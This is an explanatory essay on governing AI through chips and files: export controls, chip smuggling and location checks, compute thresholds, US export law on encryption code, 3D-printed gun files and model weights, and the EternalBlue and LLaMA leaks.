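Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that can be as large as several football fields. These buildings need cooling equipment, permits and a great deal of electricity. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide were in the same size class in 2023 as its example in Iowa. An owner might hide one underground, but at considerable cost. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what it is running, and most large ones run ordinary software rather than AI. The regulator needs information from the operator to tell which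 ones are used for AI.

Regulators can also count chips, and each type has a known speed, but algorithms have no comparable unit. An algorithm may be a single idea that fits in an email, and once a researcher publishes it, there is no practical way to stop others from using it.

The fourth property, a concentrated supply chain, may be the most important. According to the paper, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes and that took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Nvidia designed over 90 percent of such chips in data centres. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

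Trained models also score high for having few suppliers, since few companies can afford to develop one at the frontier. But this only helps a regulator who acts before the weights are leaked or released, because afterwards anyone with a copy could supply the model to others.

The paper proposes several ways of using these properties. Manufacturers could register each chip and its owner, much as inspectors keep track of nuclear material. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could identify large customers and report very large jobs. More speculatively, a chip could stop working unless a regulator periodically renewed its licence. The paper warns that criminals might find a way to use this off switch and that a government could abuse it. The authors disagreed about which of the ideas were desirable, and several of them worked at OpenAI, which would have been subject to some of these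 rules.

### Export controls, smuggling and rented chips

The United States has put the argument into practice mainly through export controls. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia then designed products that fell just below the performance limits. A year later, the department tightened the limits in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

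In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licence requirement for AI chips and the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration declined to enforce it. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025) puts the H200 about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products.

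The Commerce Department then set conditions for these sales in January 2026. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), a company may ship China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it ships to American customers, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* reports that the administration approved exports of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Fewer may have arrived, since Chinese officials were reportedly discouraging purchases at the start of the year (Deccan Chronicle, *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*, 2026).

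Some chips have reached China without a licence. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China, including servers full of Nvidia chips. Reuters notes that smugglers ship servers through intermediary companies in third countries, so even a two-ton system can travel as ordinary freight. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said there was no evidence of smuggling, and once remarked that one of the company's systems weighed nearly two tons and wouldn't fit in a backpack. But on December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German website for investors.

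A Chinese company can rent AI chips in a foreign data centre and send its work there over the internet, which was legal until recently. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that remote access supplied about 24 percent of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this route. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere that will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "TPP". TPP measures processing performance by combining a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, and 12 million units equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators that already serve such customers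 have 90 days to get a licence. Most exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because the department thinks companies there are more likely than usual to pass chips on.

Enforcing all this would be easier if the government knew where the chips were. One proposed method is to have a chip exchange signals with servers at known locations. Signals in an optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so if a chip's reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 km from the server. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away than it is, but can't make it seem closer.

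Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had developed software that could indicate which country a chip is in, and offered it to customers as an option. Smugglers presumably wouldn't install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make location checks compulsory for advanced AI chips and require reports of diversion. Nvidia has opposed such legislation. In late November 2026 Reuters reported that Congress might include the bill in its annual defence act, which was expected to pass in December.

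### How many chips it takes to run a stolen model

Export controls on AI chips are designed largely to limit who can train a powerful model. Someone who obtains a model's weights can run it with far fewer chips than it took to train.

Take Kimi K3, whose weights come to 1.4 TB by the simple calculation, or 1,400 GB. An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory:

$$\frac{1{,}400 \text{ GB}}{80 \text{ GB per chip}} = 17.5$$

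So the weights fill 18 chips, or 20 at the published size of 1.56 TB. A working installation needs somewhat more, because the chips also have to store the text that the model is processing and the results of intermediate calculations. Even then, it is only a few servers that fit in a back room, too small to spot by satellite.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Meta trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 2,048 chips, but its 130 GB of weights fit on two chips with 80 GB of memory each. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the weights to about 33 GB, small enough for one chip or the memory of an expensive laptop, though it usually makes the answers a little worse. At this precision, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 GB and runs on an ordinary laptop.

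The 750-chip threshold in the November 2026 rule is quite strict as a limit on training. *Computing Power* assumes that an H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations per second and that a developer gets about 30 percent of this in practice. On those assumptions, 750 chips would need nearly three years to repeat the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and about 14 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, a total that US policy has used to identify very large training runs. But the same 750 chips could hold 41 copies of Kimi K3's weights, and each copy could answer requests from many people.

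The comparison with uranium fails because people can copy model weights. Weights are otherwise more like enriched uranium than a bomb design, because the developer has already done the expensive work that someone who stole a design would still have to do. *Computing Power*, which argues for controlling chips, concedes that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the release of weights.

Chips still limit how much somebody can do with a stolen model. According to the paper, running a popular model for all its users takes many times more computing than training it did. A criminal who wanted to offer Kimi K3 to millions of people, or to run tens of thousands of copies at once, would need a large data centre and might attract attention, but one who wanted help with a single attack would not. Chip controls are therefore more useful against leaks when the danger grows with the amount of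 use, as it probably does with mass fraud, than when it can come from a few good answers, as people fear with biological weapons.

### Thresholds that become outdated

Training is getting cheaper as well. Developers keep finding algorithms that reach the same level of ability with less computing. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Their range was wide, from about 5 to 14 months. If *C*₀ is the compute needed today and *h* is the halving time, then after *t* months a developer needs

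$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

With a halving time of eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take one eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10²⁵, in two years. It would take about one twenty-eighth as many at the fast end of the range, and a little under a third at the slow end. These figures exclude improvements in the chips themselves, which also lower the price of each operation.

A fixed threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. If the estimate holds, two years after the first models crossed that threshold, a developer could have matched them with a training run well below it. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but would then have to deal with more developers each year, many of them small. *Computing Power*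 recommends reviewing such thresholds at least annually.

The same paper has a partial answer. The compute needed for a given level of ability falls, but the compute used for the best models has been rising, because developers use the savings to make them better. As long as this continues, a threshold can still identify the leading companies. That helps if the main concern is what the most advanced models might do, but not if some fixed level of ability is already dangerous, since more people can reach that level every year. Developers can also get around a shortage of chips by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

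Compute was never a good guide to the danger of some specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. The 2023 order therefore set a threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences that was a thousand times lower than its general one. That solves part of the problem, but at that scale a regulator would also have to watch university laboratories.

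*Computing Power* suggests that chip controls may affect when people get a capability, and who gets it first, more than whether they get it at all. Judge Warren made a similar point in 1979. When lawyers told him that other countries would have the hydrogen bomb sooner or later, he replied that time itself is sometimes very important. The delay helps if somebody uses it, for example to develop vaccines or fix vulnerable software before the capability spreads.

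### The five questions for uranium, DNA and chips

1. *Can a holder copy the thing cheaply?* Nobody can copy uranium or a chip, and making more of either takes an industrial plant. DNA is less clear-cut. Ordering it involves a company each time, but living things reproduce, so a regulator has the best chance of preventing harm before the first delivery.

2. *Does each use consume material?* A bomb destroys its material, and a reactor gradually uses up its fuel. A chip is more like the reactor than the fuel, since it can go on calculating for years. Cutting off exports stops a country from adding chips but doesn't take away the ones that it has.

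3. *Can its movement be detected?* Uranium and plutonium give off radiation, which helps inspectors at borders. Chips don't, although a big cluster of them uses a conspicuous amount of power. A parcel of DNA looks like any other small parcel, so the check has to happen at the company that makes it.

4. *Can it be recalled or repaired?* Officials can seize uranium or chips if they find them, and nobody will have kept a duplicate. A host can also cut off a customer who rents chips remotely. With DNA, a company can tell the authorities who received an order, but can't be sure of getting all the material back.

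5. *Is there an identifiable party to sanction?* Usually there is. Governments answer for nuclear plants, and DNA companies, chip makers and data centres all have addresses and something to lose. Smugglers use front companies to make themselves harder to identify.

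## Encryption software, gun files and model weights under US export law

Customs officers can inspect a crate of chips, but they have no shipment to inspect when someone posts a file on a website. The United States nonetheless tried to apply its export laws to encryption software in the 1990s, to designs for printable guns from 2013, and to AI model weights in January 2025. Each time, officials had to decide how to treat people who made the file available to everyone instead of selling it to a foreigner.

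### Phil Zimmermann and the printed program

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of its history, it mainly interested governments and armies. Into the 1990s, the US State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition, and anyone who wanted to export it needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Judge Fletcher (1999) quotes a State Department official who explained the restriction by saying that the spread of such software would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to keep their messages from the US government.

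In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Other people put it on the internet, and foreigners were soon using it. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Convicting him wouldn't have removed PGP from anyone's computer.

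PGP's supporters also found that they could export it lawfully by printing it. MIT Press published the program's code as a book in 1995. Two years later supporters took a newer version out of the country in books totaling more than 6,000 pages, and volunteers in Europe scanned them and corrected the errors. By then the export rules covered encryption code on a floppy disk or CD-ROM but not on paper. Fletcher notes that the government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, so publishers couldn't be sure their books would stay exempt.

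Nobody could print a large model in the same way. At four characters for each 16-bit parameter and 5,000 characters to a page, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model would fill 52 million pages. But exporters of weights have never needed to print them, because American export law later became much more relaxed about files published online.

### Bernstein and Junger go to court

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and two computer programs, and later wrote out the programs' steps in English. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish any of this, and officials told him he needed one for all of it, including the paper. They changed their minds about the paper in June 1995, after he sued.

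The programs were *source code*, the text that a programmer writes and other programmers can read. Before a computer can run source code, another program has to translate it into *object code*, a string of ones and zeros. The government wanted to control both, arguing that encryption code was a tool. Bernstein's position was that he was a scientist publishing his work.

By the time the case reached the federal appeals court in San Francisco, President Clinton had moved the licensing of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department. Under the department's rules, posting encryption software on a website counted as an export unless the person posting it took adequate steps to keep foreigners from getting it. Officials decided each application by asking whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or pass the application to the President,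 who had no deadline. Applicants couldn't seek court review of the final decision.

Two of the three judges ruled for Bernstein in May 1999. They held that the rules were a *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts regard as the most serious kind of interference with free speech. They objected especially to officials' nearly unlimited discretion and the lack of safeguards for applicants. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* quotes Fletcher comparing cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations.

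The victory didn't last as a precedent because the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the trial judge.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had a similar dispute with the Commerce Department when he wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The department let him export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code but said he might need a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley*, Judge Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

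Martin accepted that the government could sometimes restrict source code. Since code also does things, a court should consider what it does when deciding whether a restriction is justified. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce the harm "in a direct and material way". This test would be hard to pass if foreigners could already download the same program elsewhere. But the court never applied the test to Junger's programs. The rules had changed during his case too, so the court sent it back for the trial judge to consider the new ones.

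### Publishing a file to escape the controls

Rules issued in January 2000 let people post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they sent the government a copy or the web address. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped that requirement for code using standard encryption methods.

This brought encryption closer to other software. American export rules generally treat software as *published* once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and they exclude most published software from the controls. In the 1990s the government had denied encryption this exclusion, along with the exceptions for fundamental research and for software that foreigners could already get elsewhere.

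The exclusion makes sense for a program that anyone can download, since requiring a licence would protect nothing. It also spares the government many free-speech lawsuits. But it creates a strange incentive. Suppose an American company needs a licence to send a program to a certain foreign customer. Emailing the program without one is illegal, but posting it publicly, where that customer can also download it, usually isn't.

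Few companies will give away a valuable product just to avoid filing an application. That incentive matters more to people who don't plan to charge for the file, such as academics, hobbyists and developers of open-weight models.

### Whether encryption was impossible to control, and whether it should have been

People sometimes cite PGP as proof that governments can't control code. The history supports something narrower. The government couldn't keep a free program away from foreigners, but it had a good deal of influence over companies. In the mid-1990s Netscape, which made the leading web browser, gave foreign customers a version whose encryption keys had only 40 secret bits, while Americans could get one with 128. A 40-bit key has

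$$2^{40} \approx 1.1 \text{ trillion}$$

possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found one by trying the possibilities on a network of ordinary workstations and a few larger machines, which took eight days. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values, far too many for anyone to search that way.

Export controls weakened the encryption that many foreigners used because they restrained Netscape, which had a business to protect. They had less effect on Zimmermann, who was giving his program away. A licence rule for model weights would probably also restrain large American companies much more than individuals who already had a copy.

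Most people would now say that the spread of encryption did more good than harm, and that the weak versions sold abroad made innocent users less safe. Encryption protects the person who uses it, and people came to rely on it for shopping, banking and private conversation. Criminals use it too, and intelligence agencies presumably lost access to some messages, though the public can't check how many.

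That judgement is about encryption, not files in general. Someone could copy a model that helped people make biological weapons as easily as PGP, and the benefits of private email would have no bearing on whether to allow it. A file can be harmful even if its copies are hard to stop, and that difficulty is, if anything, a reason to decide before the first release whether to allow it.

### The gun files that stayed online

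In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. The gun has no serial number for the police to trace. Within days the State Department told the group to take the files down while officials decided whether the arms-export rules covered them. The group complied, but people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days, according to news reports, and others posted copies on file-sharing sites.

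Defense Distributed sued, and in 2016 a federal appeals court in New Orleans refused to lift the restriction while the case continued. The judges compared the harm that each possible mistake would cause. If they wrongly kept the files down, Defense Distributed could still publish later, but copies of files wrongly allowed online would stay there more or less forever. The judges didn't decide whether the files were speech, despite Popular Science's headline, *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren’t Free Speech, Court Rules*.

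Judge Warren had reasoned the same way about the hydrogen bomb article in 1979. This reasoning is a good argument for acting before publication, but it was weaker in 2016 because copies of the Liberator files had already been online for three years.

In 2018 the State Department settled the case and agreed to let the group publish. The group put the files back on its website that July. Several states sued, and on July 31 a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement from taking effect. New Jersey's attorney general had separately threatened legal action, and by that day the group had taken the files down. Judge Krause (2026) writes in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that from August to November the group took orders through its website and mailed the files to customers on USB drives and SD cards.

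In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state, except a licensed or registered manufacturer, computer files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. The law covers distribution "by any means", which includes mailing a drive to a customer.

In January 2020 the federal government moved many civilian firearms from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's, which ordinarily do not control published files. The Commerce Department made an exception for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun or its frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism. Posting these files online can still require a licence. The states thought the new rule was too weak and persuaded a judge to block the transfer of gun files to Commerce Department control, but an appeals court lifted that order in 2021.

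The gun rule shows that officials can write exceptions to the exclusion for published software. They could presumably write one for a dangerous class of model weights, if the courts upheld it.

Defense Distributed put its files back online in 2020 and, according to Krause, still distributes them. It now turns away visitors outside the United States and those in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. The law therefore changed how this company behaves, but did little about the copies other people already had. The company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), say in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that its releases in 2012–2013 and 2018 led to millions of downloads.

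Gun files do limited damage because someone still has to make the gun. Blackman and Flores point out that this takes a printer, other software, materials and some judgement, and Popular Science had a low opinion of even the finished Liberator as a weapon. A small AI model can run on a laptop, and laptops are much more common than good 3D printers.

### The 2026 ruling on gun code

Defense Distributed also challenged New Jersey's restrictions, and the case moved between courts in Texas and New Jersey for years. On February 12, 2026, Krause and two other judges ruled against the company. They agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but held that it doesn't cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use.

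To decide which kind it is dealing with, a court has to look at the type of code, who is communicating with whom, how they use the code, what it is for, and what it communicates, if anything. Krause rejected the idea that code deserves protection merely because somebody could learn from it. She used an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr: nobody has a constitutional right to rob a bank, even though doing so may be the best way to teach someone else how.

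She also rejected the comparison between code and sheet music, which Martin had used in Junger's case. She reasoned that playing music is always expressive, whereas a program can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She thought navigation charts were a better comparison, because courts have treated them as technical tools even though they contain information.

The judges did not decide whether the Liberator files are speech. The company had listed many types of file, including plain text about gun laws, without explaining which ones could program a printer or what they communicated. It had declined the trial judge's offer of a chance to add those details. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code, but only if they can persuade judges that it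 is expressive.

In August, the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case. New Jersey first said it wouldn't respond, but the Court requested a response in September, and the state filed one on November 25. The Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) showed no decision as of December 2, 2026.

### The first export control on model weights

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, introduced the first US export control on model weights. It covered models that took 10²⁶ or more operations to train. The control was part of the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which is best known for its limits on chips.

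A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of words, or fragments of words, in the training text. For each fragment, the software performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on 1.4 trillion fragments, which gives about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. The threshold was more than 180 times higher.

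The rule applied only to *closed* weights, those the developer hadn't published, as Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) describes. This matched the usual exclusion for published software. The bureau also judged that the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks for the time being. It knew of no open-weight model that had reached the threshold. It also didn't want to control closed models weaker than the best open ones, since a foreign buyer refused a licence could download a better open one.

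That last point is sensible, but it meant that the most permissive developer in the world set the limit. If a company anywhere published a model as strong as a controlled American one, there would be little reason to keep controlling the American one.

A developer needed a licence to send controlled weights abroad, unless an exception applied. The most important exception depended on where the recipient was based. According to the legal summary *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a developer that met certain conditions could send weights without an individual licence to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in allied and partner countries. A British company could qualify, but not a Chinese-owned one. Selling access to a hosted model is different from exporting its weights.

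An American developer with a closed model above the threshold would have needed a licence to give one copy to a Chinese partner. But it could have posted the weights on Hugging Face without a licence, and the partner and everyone else could have downloaded them there. The exclusion creates the same incentive to publish other software, though a model like this is a far more expensive product.

A licence rule also does little to prevent theft, because thieves don't apply for licences. It mainly serves to stop a company from deliberately transferring the weights, and perhaps to make it more careful about where it stores them.

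The control was never tested, because the government abandoned the rule before companies had to comply with it. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, with compliance required from May 15, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with paperwork.

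Nothing similar for weights seems to have replaced it by December 2026. The Commerce Department's rules of January and November 2026 cover chips and remote access to them. The later proposals against Chinese open-weight models mostly concern files coming into the country rather than exports.

### Are model weights speech?

If the government tried to restrict the publication of weights, a developer would probably sue, citing Bernstein and Junger. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. Engineers write the algorithms in programming languages, then read and discuss each other's work, much as Bernstein did with Snuffle. Nobody discusses a model's trillions of parameters one at a time, and because weights tell a machine what to do, Mark and Scher compare them to object code.

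As Krause points out, the judges in Bernstein's case expressed no opinion on whether object code is protected as speech, because they had no evidence about whether people used it to express anything. Mark and Scher are therefore wrong to say that the court refused to protect it.

Another appeals court went further in 2001, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a case about a program that decrypted DVDs. It presumed that the First Amendment covers both source code and object code when one programmer uses them to communicate with another. The publisher still lost, because the court found that the law targeted the program's function rather than any information it conveyed to people.

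Krause's 2026 ruling, issued after Mark and Scher's paper, gives their conclusion some support. A company that copies weights to a data centre so that customers can use the model doesn't seem to be expressing much. But her test depends on context, and a researcher who publishes weights for other scientists to study has a better argument that doing so is expressive. Mark and Scher note that even specialists mostly don't understand how the numbers inside a model work, but that may not be decisive, since scientists often publish data for others to interpret.

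In the Defense Distributed petition, Blackman and Flores take a broader view of code, arguing that the First Amendment covers any code that communicates something, without further proof that it is expressive. They say a court should consider what the code does only when deciding whether the government had a good enough reason to restrict it. Their argument is about gun files, but it could also apply to model weights. They call the gun files "mere information stores" that do nothing until somebody uses them with other software, which is also a fair description of a file of weights.

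Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person writes with a language model as that person's speech, but they argue that this doesn't make the weights speech, or the model a speaker with rights of its own. They are responding to a possible objection that a court can't separate what a model does from what it expresses, because its whole function is to produce language.

Even if weights are speech, the government could probably require a licence to publish them in some cases. Mark and Scher think that approval rules can survive if they give developers enough procedural protection. The encryption rules that Fletcher struck down had vague criteria, no final deadline and no appeal to a court. A licensing rule for publishing weights would be more likely to survive if it applied to a defined danger, set a deadline for decisions and let developers challenge a refusal in court.

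Banning the publication of AI *research* would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to require proof of a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, much as Judge Warren did with the hydrogen bomb article. The government may therefore have more legal freedom to control weights than research, but weights are easy to copy, and a well-funded rival could use the published research to train a similar model anyway.

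### The five questions for code under export law

1. *Can a holder copy the thing cheaply?* Yes, in all three cases. A gun file still needs a printer and materials to become a gun, and weights need chips to run, but a copy of PGP needed only an ordinary computer.

2. *Does each use consume material?* The files themselves never run out. Each printed gun uses up plastic, but that doesn't give an export officer much to control.

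3. *Can its movement be detected?* Officials can see a public website, and they noticed the Liberator files within days. They have little chance of noticing a private transfer, especially if the sender encrypts it.

4. *Can it be recalled or repaired?* Defense Distributed could take the files off its own website, and did so more than once. Neither the company nor the State Department could take them off anyone else's.

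5. *Is there an identifiable party to sanction?* Zimmermann, Bernstein, Junger and Wilson all acted under their own names, so the government knew whom to investigate or refuse a licence. It had no such advantage with the strangers who copied PGP and the gun files and posted them again.

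## The EternalBlue leak of 2017 and the LLaMA leak of 2023

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Meta lost control of their files, whereas Phil Zimmermann and Cody Wilson had wanted strangers to have theirs. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools, including one named EternalBlue. In March 2023, someone put Meta's language model LLaMA on a public file-sharing network, about a week after Meta began offering it to approved researchers.

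Neither owner could get the leaked copies back. Attacks that used EternalBlue did billions of dollars of damage within three months, while nobody appears to have traced a serious crime to the leaked copy of LLaMA. Yet EternalBlue was easier to deal with in one respect, because Microsoft could patch the Windows flaw it exploited.

### The flaw the NSA kept to itself

An *exploit* is code that uses a flaw in software to break into a computer. The EternalBlue exploit used a flaw in Microsoft Windows that let an attacker take control of a computer over a network. The NSA reportedly knew about the flaw for more than five years without telling Microsoft, which would have fixed it and made it useless for spying.

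The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016, when they released some of the agency's tools and announced an auction for others. Lawfare's *Shadow Brokers Redux* describes the auction as looking more like a publicity stunt than a way to make money, and the group later gave the files away. A real sale would have been difficult anyway, because a buyer would have wanted exclusive access and the sellers couldn't have proved that they hadn't kept a copy.

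The NSA learned of the theft and warned Microsoft. Microsoft's notice of the software repair, or *patch*, *MS17-010* (2017), is dated March 14, 2017. Two days later, CISA's *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017), a US government notice, encouraged users to install the patch. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on April 14. Roberts (2017) reported alarm among security experts that afternoon in *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks*, then added in an update that Microsoft had announced late that night that it had already patched the flaws.

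Anyone who kept a supported version of Windows up to date had protection from EternalBlue a month before it became public. But a Chinese hacking group had reportedly been using the NSA's exploit since March 2016, probably after coming across it.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

On May 12, four weeks after the leak, a program called WannaCry began to spread. It was *ransomware*, which scrambles the files on a computer and demands money to restore them. It was also a worm, which copies itself from one machine to the next without anyone's help. The program took up less than 4 megabytes, which a gigabit connection can carry in about three hundredths of a second. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) confirmed that WannaCry used the exploits stolen from the NSA.

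The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, reports that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017) gives a higher figure from that December: more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries.

WannaCry also hit England's National Health Service (NHS). It locked staff at 34 hospital trusts out of their devices and disrupted at least 46 more, some of which had shut down their email as a precaution and gone back to pen and paper. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the real total was over 19,000. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

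That evening a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in the program, which stopped it from locking any more machines. The attack might otherwise have lasted much longer. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser, credited the researcher in the *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017) and added, "Next time, we're not going to get so lucky." He also blamed North Korea for the attack, and doubted that the attackers had made much money, since victims soon found that paying didn't unlock their computers.

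Estimates of WannaCry's cost differ widely. CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* attributes its headline figure to Cyence, a cyber-risk modeling company, but reports that other groups expected losses in the hundreds of millions. Two months later, Insurance Journal (2017) put the cost at $8 billion in an article about a study Cyence had written with the insurance market Lloyd's of London. All these figures are rough. Britain's health department didn't even know how much the disruption had cost its own hospitals.

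The second attack, NotPetya, came on June 27. It looked like ransomware but mainly destroyed data. The attackers targeted Ukraine by hiding it in an update to accounting software widely used there, and it spread to companies around the world. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate from the security company ESET that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million.

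ITPro's *Cyber attacks could cost the global economy £40 billion* repeats an estimate from July 2017 that NotPetya had cost the world $850 million. That was much too low, because three victims alone together lost nearly $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. One of them, the Pennsylvania hospital group Heritage Valley, couldn't use some of its most important medical systems for about a week. The American and British governments blamed Russia in February 2018, and Meyer (2018) reported this under the headline *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*. Bossert later confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg that the White House had estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

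EternalBlue caused only part of that damage. NotPetya also used a second tool that collected passwords from infected computers, and the trade blog SmarterMSP points out that this put even patched machines at risk. An attacker could use the stolen passwords to enter a computer that no longer had the flaw.

### The patch spread too, but not everywhere

EternalBlue was easy to copy, and so was the patch. Microsoft only had to send the same small update to everybody who used Windows, and most of them wanted it. Microsoft didn't need to know who had the exploit or where they were.

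At the White House briefing, a reporter noted that the infections were widely scattered and asked about the attackers' motive. Bossert answered that the pattern reflected the quality of the victims' defences, not the attackers' intentions. This fits what happened in the NHS, where every infected organisation had Windows computers that were either unpatched or too old to receive the patch. The computers that were too old ran Windows XP and were a minority. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the update was available but nobody had installed it.

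NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, had warned hospitals with critical alerts in March and April. But the health department had no formal way of checking whether hospitals acted on such advice. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 of the 236 trusts. None had passed, and the agency had no power to make them improve.

Even a small share of missed updates leaves many targets. If 10 million computers have a flaw and their owners patch 97 percent of them, 300,000 remain vulnerable, which is about the higher estimate of how many WannaCry hit. Microsoft released a patch for Windows XP and other unsupported versions the day after the attack began, too late for the machines that WannaCry had already locked.

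People disagreed about who was to blame. KNAU (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to thieves stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Smith wanted governments to stop stockpiling flaws in commercial software. Bossert replied that the government told companies about almost 90 percent of the flaws it found and kept the rest for national security. He thought the NSA was not to blame for what North Korea did with one of those flaws.

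Both men had something to defend, since Microsoft had written the flawed software and the NSA had lost the exploit. I think most readers would agree with Smith about who carried the risk. The NSA benefited from keeping the exploit secret, while hospitals and shipping companies suffered the damage when it leaked. But his comparison to stolen missiles understates the problem, because the military would have noticed missing missiles, and a thief could have fired each one only once.

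### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023. It came in four sizes, and the largest was the 65-billion-parameter model used in the earlier examples. Researchers at universities, public bodies, charities and company laboratories could apply for access through an online form, and Meta decided case by case. Those it approved accepted a licence for noncommercial research and received a link to download the weights.

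This process let Meta check who the applicants were and gave it grounds for complaint if they broke the terms, but it couldn't stop them from copying the files. On March 3, a week after the announcement, a BitTorrent link to the full set of models appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. At 2 bytes per parameter, the four models come to about 236 GB, which takes a little over half an hour to download on a gigabit connection. Someone also suggested on Meta's GitHub page that the company add the link to its official instructions to save bandwidth.

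Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process but defended its approach as balancing responsibility and openness. It doesn't seem to have publicly named the person who leaked the weights.
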